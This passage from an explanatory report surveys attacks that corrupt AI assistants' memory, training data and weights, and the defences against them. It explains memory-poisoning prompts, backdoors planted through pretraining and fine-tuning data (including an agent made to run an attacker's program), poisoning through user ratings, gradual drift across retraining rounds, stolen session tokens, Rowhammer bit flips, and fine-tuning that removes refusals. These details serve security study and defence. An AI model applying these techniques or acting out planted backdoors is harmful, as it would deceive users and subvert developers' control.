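Amazon welcomed the research but told Unit 42 that customers could easily prevent the attack by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left the filter off, and it agrees that the platform itself has no vulnerability. Its article repeats Amazon's assurance but reports no test with the filter on and no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work on a minimally protected agent. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a product that competes with Guardrails, and the article recommends both.

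Amazon's guidance for developers sorts memory protection into levels. At the second level, each user or session has a separate memory, and the system checks an entry's type, length and format before saving it. Unit 42's chatbot already kept users' memories separate, and the planted summary was in the expected format, so these measures would probably not have stopped the attack.

Unit 42 later found that a starter toolkit for a different Amazon product, Bedrock AgentCore, created roles with far too many permissions. According to *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, an April 2026 summary of the work by the security vendor SecureW2, any agent with such a role could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. An intruder who controlled one agent could thus reach the other agents' memories without having to deceive those agents. Amazon answered that the automatically created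 roles "should never be used in a production system".

### Businesses that ask to be remembered

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant through a link that already contains a prompt. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second request to that prompt. A typical prompt was to summarise an article and remember the site as a trusted source for future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to memorise. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

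Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some of the companies may have needed little technical skill, because a free package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for such buttons. Its promoters advertise it as a growth hack.

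These are counts of attempts. Microsoft gives its customers a search query that lists who clicked such links, but it doesn't say how many people clicked in total or how many assistants stored the request. It notes that success varied by assistant and changed over time. It also showed, with an invented website, that a click could put the site into an assistant's memory as a trusted source. Its example of harm, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended, is hypothetical. Microsoft's warning to readers that their assistant "may already be compromised" goes further than the counts support.

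The number of attempts could well be higher than 50. The review covered links in email traffic, so it would have missed website buttons whose links nobody had emailed. Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft advises customers to search for such words, and if it found its own cases the same way, it would have missed any prompt that only stated a false fact.

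Web pages and emails reach the assistant as outside material, but the link puts its text in the box where the user types. A defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content could therefore mistake the company's request for the user's. MPBench's rates for explicit commands are a poor guide to how often this works, because its commands came in material labelled as untrusted.

A user could notice the request by hovering over the button to see the full link, or by reading the prompt once the assistant opens. The stored entry is also visible in the assistant's memory settings. Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including prompt filters and controls over saved memories. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

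### What users can see and change

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users inspect and delete memories. The table shows the controls their help pages described in the second half of 2026. Some of these controls depend on the user's plan or region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | A summary, saved memories, and sources under some replies | A list of topics, each of which opens to show its text | Saved information and a memory summary |
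| Edit | Correct the summary or a saved memory, or say so in a chat | Edit a topic, or say so in a chat | Edit a saved entry |
| Delete | Delete the memory and also the chat, file or app connection it came from | Delete a topic, or reset everything | Delete a saved entry |
| Switch off | Turn memory off, or use a temporary chat | Pause memory, or use an incognito chat | Turn personal context off, or use a temporary chat |

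Claude's list gives the fullest view of what the system remembers. Anthropic introduced it in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the list contains everything Claude remembers. ChatGPT's summary can leave details out, and OpenAI warns that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it, so a user who finds nothing suspicious in the summary can't be sure that no one has tampered with ChatGPT's memory.

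After a user deletes a suspicious conversation, Claude keeps the memories it took from that chat, and ChatGPT keeps any that were saved separately. In ChatGPT, deleting a false memory also doesn't delete the email or chat it came from, and OpenAI advises removing the information everywhere it appears. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches memory back on.

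The vendors say less about whether outside content can cause an assistant to save a memory. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT treats a claim in a stranger's email when its memory draws on a connected Gmail account. Claude saves topics on its own during a chat. It also shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud, so what comes up in a task carries over into later chats. Anthropic mentions safeguards but doesn't say whether a document that Claude reads can cause a save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes saving as something the user does in the settings or asks for in a chat, and Rehberger's attack worked by making a stranger's text look like such a request. Gemini can now also use past chats to personalise its answers. Google notes that turning personalisation off for one chat doesn't stop that chat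 from influencing others.

Users may not learn that a memory has been saved when it happens. If a user allows Claude to remember sensitive topics such as health, Claude displays a notice each time it saves something on one, but Anthropic describes no notice for ordinary information such as a colleague's new email address. Companies that pay for Claude can't easily check on their employees' behalf, because Anthropic does not let account owners view individual memories in the settings and does not log members' edits to them, though owners can find the entries in a data export.

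### How common real attacks are

News coverage can make the threat look more advanced than it is. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and your AI assistant is already lying to you"), says in his headline that hackers now rewrite memories instead of cracking passwords. The article is about MemGhost, which researchers tested on a benchmark. It reports that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data in 49% of cases, but this figure comes from that research and not from real victims.

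TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports another warning from the security company Forcepoint. In Forcepoint's hypothetical example, an assistant reads hidden text on a travel page and a month later sends a stranded passenger to a fake booking service. TechRadar adds that the attack has worked in demonstrations on Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as well as on ChatGPT and Gemini.

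The clearest statement about criminal use comes from *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026). It cites a head of threat intelligence who says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the public record, where the only attempts found in large numbers are the marketing prompts that Microsoft counted.

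The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. Someone who follows a slanted recommendation may never connect it with a button they clicked weeks earlier, and vendors don't publish how many false memories they have found or removed. Criminals may also have had little reason to bother so far, since ordinary phishing emails make money sooner and don't depend on what an assistant stores. They have more reason to try as people let assistants handle their mail and payments.

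## Changing behaviour through training data and feedback

An assistant's owner can, in principle, open its memory and delete a false entry. A false claim in the model's weights is much harder to find, because training spreads it over billions of numbers that have no meaning individually. Outsiders can introduce such a claim without access to the weights, because they supply much of the training data, including web pages, examples written by contractors, and users' conversations and ratings.

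### How an example changes the weights

Training repeats one small step many times:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

As before, θ stands for the weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts its training examples badly. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it from the weights improves the predictions. The learning rate η sets the size of each change.

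The training program usually works on a batch of examples and averages their gradients. If a batch contains B examples and an outsider wrote one of them, the rule becomes:

θ_new = θ_old − (η/B)(g_outsider + g_2 + … + g_B)

Each g is the gradient of the loss on one example. The outsider chooses the text that determines g_outsider, and the developer's own program subtracts that gradient from the weights.

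Whether one example among millions affects the model depends on the gradients from the other examples. Thousands of ordinary documents name Paris as the capital of France, and their gradients counteract the gradient from a document that names Lyon. But hardly any ordinary document contains a made-up string of symbols, so if the outsider's documents train the model on what to write after that string, almost nothing in the rest of the data counteracts them.

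### Damage, false beliefs and backdoors

Poisoned training data can make a model worse overall, change its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general degradation. They trained pairs of small language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

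Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple theory predicts that a equals 2. Training ideally ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift in the weights raises the loss by an amount about proportional to the square of the shift. The shift is proportional to ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data, which in their theory push the exponent below 2, so that small amounts of poison do more harm than the simple theory predicts. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so applying the curve to other models is risky.

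Most attackers would have little use for general degradation, because it takes a larger share of corrupted text than a backdoor does and routine tests would reveal it. Those tests would miss a false belief unless they covered its subject, and would miss a backdoor unless they happened to include its trigger.

### Getting text into a pretraining set

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it from the web. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, at about $60. Some such collections list web addresses, and users download the content themselves. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new material there.

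Comment sections are another route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers found comment systems on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes this feasible.

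The real number could be higher. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues swapped their text into saved copies of pages instead of posting it on live websites, so the estimate doesn't account for any spam protection that would have blocked the post. It also relies on a single developer's filters.

### The study of 250 documents

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

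The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text.

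The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair but rough description. The researchers tried only three counts, so the number needed lies between 100 and 250 and could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. That is still far less than the twentyfold difference in clean text.

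An experiment that used less compute supported the result with a different behaviour. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each one was less effective when many were packed into the same batch. A batch produces only one update step, however many poisoned examples it contains, so the reason may be that the model needs a certain number of steps to learn the behaviour.

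### Why gibberish limits the conclusion

A model that produces gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance at worst. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours can be measured only after further training has taught the model to follow instructions. Anthropic therefore limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

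Producing noise is presumably among the easiest behaviours to teach, since any noise will do. An agent that sends a user's files to an attacker has to recognise the right situation, choose the right files and use its tools correctly, and teaching this may take many more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about data theft and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones.

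The pretraining experiments also stopped before the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Those stages might weaken a backdoor. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

### What survives clean training

Two 2026 studies followed poison from pretraining through later, clean training, with opposite results.

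In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data poisoned to plant a backdoor, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's own request. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests with the company name and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The rate for the company name rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

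These figures count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. A model that did so in 8% of tries would score about 93% on this measure. Hu and colleagues use this measure because, they argue, a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure is reasonable for estimating the danger to a company, but it overstates the risk in any single task.

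The backdoor barely showed until the model learned the format of conversations in later training, and two further rounds of clean training left it almost unchanged. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command. The poison generally worked better as technical documents describing the behaviour than as sample conversations showing it. Such documents are harder to filter out because they have no tell-tale format.

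The study does not confirm that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The attack sometimes succeeded with a share of only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount. But all three models trained on the same quantity of text, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

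Graf and colleagues planted a belief without a trigger, using poisoned comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. It removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

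One effect grew with model size and the other faded. The trigger may explain part of the difference, since clean training rarely affects behaviour that depends on a trigger. The variety of the poisoned data may also matter. Hu and colleagues generated documents across thousands of technical topics and dozens of styles, while each of the comment experiments repeated 40 short question-and-answer pairs. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has yet run both attacks on the same models.

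### Examples for fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should respond. Contractors often supply these examples, and an attacker could work for one. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

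That pattern does not hold for every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden bias in favour of a person, religion or country, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy still answered ordinary questions in English. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists produced without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

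A simple equation suggests how this might happen. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a weighted sum:

tendency = w_task × (is this a number list?) + w_trigger × (is Michael mentioned?)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both are always 1 in the poisoned examples, so it is impossible to tell from the data which weight matters. According to Clarke and colleagues, training on these examples alone tends to tie the effect to the task, so nothing happens when someone asks Michael's question about another subject. The clean examples are number lists with no mention of Michael and no tendency towards German. Training on them as well forces w_task down to zero, so the whole effect depends on the name.

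The effect also appeared with less unusual data. A model trained on 600 answers to Michael, each giving an obsolete bird name, rarely wrote like someone from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 answers giving other users current bird names, the model wrote that way in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. The increase was much smaller for harmful behaviour. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

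These findings can be reconciled. In the Llama experiment, every dataset contained as many harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, as poisoned requests. The datasets therefore already had the contrast that the number lists lacked, which may be why adding harmless data changed so little. In the experiment on percentages, the hidden fondness had no trigger, so clean examples of the same kind worked directly against it.

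A developer who buys data therefore learns little from testing the supplier's batch alone, because a batch that does nothing by itself may create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with similar clean examples.

### Ratings from users

An attacker who can only use a chatbot may still influence its training, because developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

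*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who can write prompts and rate the responses but cannot write the responses. The attacker wants the model to treat the "wag", an invented African animal, as real. The model would normally respond that wags don't exist, which leaves the attacker no false response to upvote. The attacker therefore asks it to flip a coin and, depending on the result, either describe the wag or state that no such animal is recognised. The attacker upvotes the description whenever it appears and downvotes the correct response.

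The coin makes both answers about equally likely, which helps the attack because of how the update rule works. The attacker can't reward a false claim the model never produces, and rewarding one it always produces would hardly change the weights. The trick also works on GPT-5, a stronger model, which gave the false answer in 43% of trials.

The researchers fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked it questions without the coin, first with two answers to choose from and then with none.

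| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two answers | Produced in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% is for coin prompts that also included the question "What is a wag?" With the coin alone, the figure was 51%. Picking at random between two answers would give 50%, so the attack may have made the model's answers about wags less certain without teaching it that wags exist. The open answers also suggest this. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim.

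The insecure code is more worrying, because the model wrote it unprompted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The code also worked, and programmers tend to accept code that works.

As in the pretraining study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so their gradients mostly do not affect the attacker's change, while the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction.

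The researchers also tried DPO, a training method that compares pairs of responses. They call the results comparable, but the figures are much lower, at about 11% with two answers to choose from and 5% in open answers. The training method seems to matter a good deal. They could not test commercial services, which may filter ratings or limit how many they accept from one account.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

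Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a system that learned from them, though it is unclear how much Tay learned. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. Its website, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

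Some of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would post whatever users wrote if they told it to "repeat after me". A program with fixed weights could do the same, and switching off the feature would have prevented those posts.

Other users led Tay to agree with hateful statements, but this can happen through the context of a conversation alone, without any lasting change. CNN also described the bot as picking up new language from the people it talked to, which would be poisoning in the sense used here. Observers suspected that Microsoft had written some of the replies itself, because Tay gave several people nearly identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

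Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a specific vulnerability but did not say what it was (The Next Web, 2016). To tell whether Tay had learned to make such remarks or was only repeating them, one would need to know whether it made them to new users who had not prompted them, and whether it still did so after a restart.

### Slow poisoning across retraining rounds

Tay failed so visibly that Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. An attacker can avoid such a visible failure by changing a system gradually, if the system retrains regularly and its owner compares each new version only with the previous one.

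Suppose an assistant approves 2% of suspicious payments, and its owner rejects any update that raises this rate by more than one percentage point above that of the last accepted version. An attacker who could add 0.8 points in each round would pass every check, and after 20 rounds the assistant would approve 18% of suspicious payments.

The update rule shows why persistence pays. If d_t is the total amount that training subtracts from the weights in round t, then after T rounds:

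θ_T = θ_0 − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T)

Changes in random directions partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, while changes in the same direction add up in full. If each round changes the weights by one step, 100 rounds of random changes would move them about 10 steps from where they started, and an attacker who always pushed in the same direction would move them 100 steps.

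Security researchers call one kind of attack "boiling the frog", after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes the attacker as always staying below the threshold at which the system would reject the input.

The method is older than today's assistants. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) applies it to a program that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile. The attacker looks for traffic mild enough that the program is about equally likely to classify it either way, then sends enough of it to change the program when it is retrained. The attacker repeats this with the updated program until the real attack gets through.

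*BEBP* (2018) describes an algorithm for poisoning intrusion detectors. In each round, the algorithm generates samples that the current detector accepts as normal but that lie close to its boundary between normal and hostile traffic. When the owner retrains the detector on these samples, the boundary shifts so that slightly more hostile traffic counts as normal. After several rounds, the detectors missed significantly more attacks.

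Those detectors separate two classes with a single boundary, so it is fairly clear where an attacker should place the next sample. A language model has no single boundary, and an outsider rarely knows when a developer retrains it or on which data. Clean training between rounds could also undo some of the attacker's progress, as it did with the German backdoor. The feedback experiment covered only one round, so it did not test whether the effect of a few hundred votes would build up over many rounds.

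An owner could compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, which would expose the rise from 2% to 18%. This works for a quantity that should stay constant, but it helps less with something the system is supposed to learn, such as which suppliers a company trusts, because legitimate learning also makes the system differ from the original.

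## Changing model weights and stored files directly

The attacks described so far work only if the system itself learns or stores the attacker's content. An intruder who can reach the weights or stored files can alter them directly. What the intruder can change depends on the level of access, which ranges from a few minutes in a user's logged-in account to a complete copy of the weights.

### Stolen sessions and open folders

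The easiest way to tamper with a system's memory is through the owner's account. An app that stays logged in keeps a session token, a string of characters that the company's servers use to confirm that the user has signed in. *Memory*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes AIKatz, a demonstration in which researchers at the company Lumia extracted these tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. An intruder with a token could pose as the user, read old conversations, plant lasting instructions and alter the chat history to hide the evidence.

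None of the three vendors accepted this as a flaw it had to fix. Anthropic closed the report because the attack is local, Microsoft replied that the attack does not bypass a security boundary, and OpenAI considered it Microsoft's job to patch. Anthropic's reason is partly fair, since an intruder on someone's computer can do plenty of harm without an AI assistant. But a false memory is stored on the vendor's servers, so it would presumably remain after the owner cleaned the computer and changed the password.

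Other agents keep their memory in ordinary files, which any person or program with write access to the folder can change. An intruder who does this chooses the exact wording, and P(written) in the earlier formula equals 1. The entry may still have no effect. Zhang and colleagues inserted false memories directly into OpenClaw to select their test cases, and only 54% of those memories produced the harmful behaviour. An intruder with lasting access could keep rewording the failed entries until they worked.

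### A tampered download

Companies that run a model themselves usually download it. Anyone who can replace the file, or pass off an imitation as the original, controls which weights those companies use. The download may also include program code, which then runs on the company's machines.

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attacker tampers with the model's code. The victim then fine-tunes the model on private data, and the finished model leaks secrets from that data when it receives trigger queries. On Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on medical conversations, the attack succeeded every time. The model's performance on its real task fell by 0.6% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights.

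A filter that looks for out-of-place words did not stop the leak. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model retains from any one example, stopped it completely. However, when a company needed fine-tuning to teach the model a new skill, differential privacy removed more than half of the improvement. Keeping private data in-house is therefore not enough if the model's code comes from somebody else. A digital signature can reveal that someone changed a file after publication, but not that the publisher tampered with it beforehand.

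### Flipping a bit on a shared graphics card

An administrator of the machine that runs a model can replace its weights. Customers who share a graphics card in the cloud should not be able to alter one another's data, but a hardware weakness called Rowhammer can let them. Memory chips hold each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells very rapidly can make charge leak from a neighbouring row until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

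One flipped bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format represents most numbers as:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Here e has five bits and m has ten. The leading bit of e is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which can dominate the layer's output.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced such faults on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also offer. They found eight bits they could flip. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

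The attacker needs only ordinary user rights, but the victim's data must be in the same bank of memory and the card's error correction must be off. Cloud customers can switch error correction off, and have some reason to, because it reduces the usable memory and can slow the card. NVIDIA recommends leaving it on as the main defence. That advice now looks weaker, because *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks on graphics cards and concludes that error correction is an insecure defence. It also cites attacks that used Rowhammer on a graphics card to gain control of the whole system, which would give another customer the administrator's powers.

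Breaking a model is much easier than giving it a particular false belief. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar only reduced accuracy, and an owner would soon notice that a classifier had become useless. They cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors by flipping bits, which would be harder to notice. Flipping a bit in the card's memory doesn't change the file on disk, so reloading the weights undoes it.

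### Fine-tuning and editing a copy of the weights

Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, publish the weights, so anyone can download and change them. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can change them just as freely. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats weight changes as a threat to open models only, because users of a closed model can't reach its weights, but this reasoning doesn't cover theft.

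Changing one copy does not change anyone else's. The changed copy becomes a danger to others when its holder uses it to cause harm, builds a product on it, or publishes it as though it were the original.

The simplest way to change a copy is to fine-tune it. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy supplies the whole batch and sets the learning rate and the number of steps, unlike an outsider who poisons a developer's training data.

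This can take very little training, because the model often already has the necessary ability. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), write that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" to a model's underlying capabilities. A model that refuses to explain something may still have the explanation in its weights, in which case an attacker only has to train away the refusal.

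In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on 64 harmful examples. Its responses to harmful requests then scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They also ran nine kinds of attack on 21 smaller models, five of which had added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's harmfulness score was above 0.74 under at least one attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

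Fine-tuning usually shifts a great many weights at once, whereas model editing aims to change a single association, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a simplified picture, a layer of the model multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, by a matrix W. The result is a list v, which represents what the model associates with that subject. To replace v with a new association v*, an editor changes the matrix to:

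W_new = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so kᵀk is a single number. Multiplying W_new by k gives v*, while an input with no overlap with k gives the same result as before. A general test of the model could easily miss such an edit. In practice, inputs for related subjects overlap, so an edit about one Paris landmark might also change what the model associates with another.

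There is less evidence on how well defences withstand editing than on how well they withstand fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists editing as a threat but notes that tests of tamper resistance have mainly covered fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds pruning (removing some of the weights), merging models and inserting backdoors to the list of threats, and warns that current safeguards typically fail against these kinds of changes.

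### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train models that keep their safeguards after an attacker has fine-tuned them. Their method, TAR, begins with a model whose dangerous knowledge a simpler technique has already suppressed. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary version of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
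2. Measure how well that version now handles the dangerous subject.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the attack would have done worse, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

The training objective is:

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. The loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is bad at the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity has changed little. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

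Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with an L_TR that trains the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word than with the more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss. The negative loss trains the model to make the attacker's predictions as bad as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

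The test of TAR used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. Averaged across 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default, the score afterwards was 64.9% for a model protected by RMU, an older method of suppressing knowledge, and 35.2% for one protected by TAR.

The versions of TAR for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After the attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

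### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR tries to stop an attacker from recovering knowledge the model learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the dangerous material before training, so that there would be little to recover. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

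O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on scientific text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times more than the post-training defences in the comparison. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

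But filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in their context. They did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web might find such a passage. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped defend against supplied passages. None of the combined defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

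TAR and filtering are designed to keep a model from regaining a large body of knowledge that the developer identified in advance. Someone who wants a model to favour one company, or to obey a secret trigger, can teach it to do so with a small set of examples, and removing biology texts from the training data does not prevent that.

### Later tests of both defences

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on both defences at several learning rates. The table shows the average number of steps a model took to score above 60% on questions about biological threats.

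| Learning rate | Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached in 510 | No figure |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | No figure |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 | No figure |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | Not reached in 510 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 126 |

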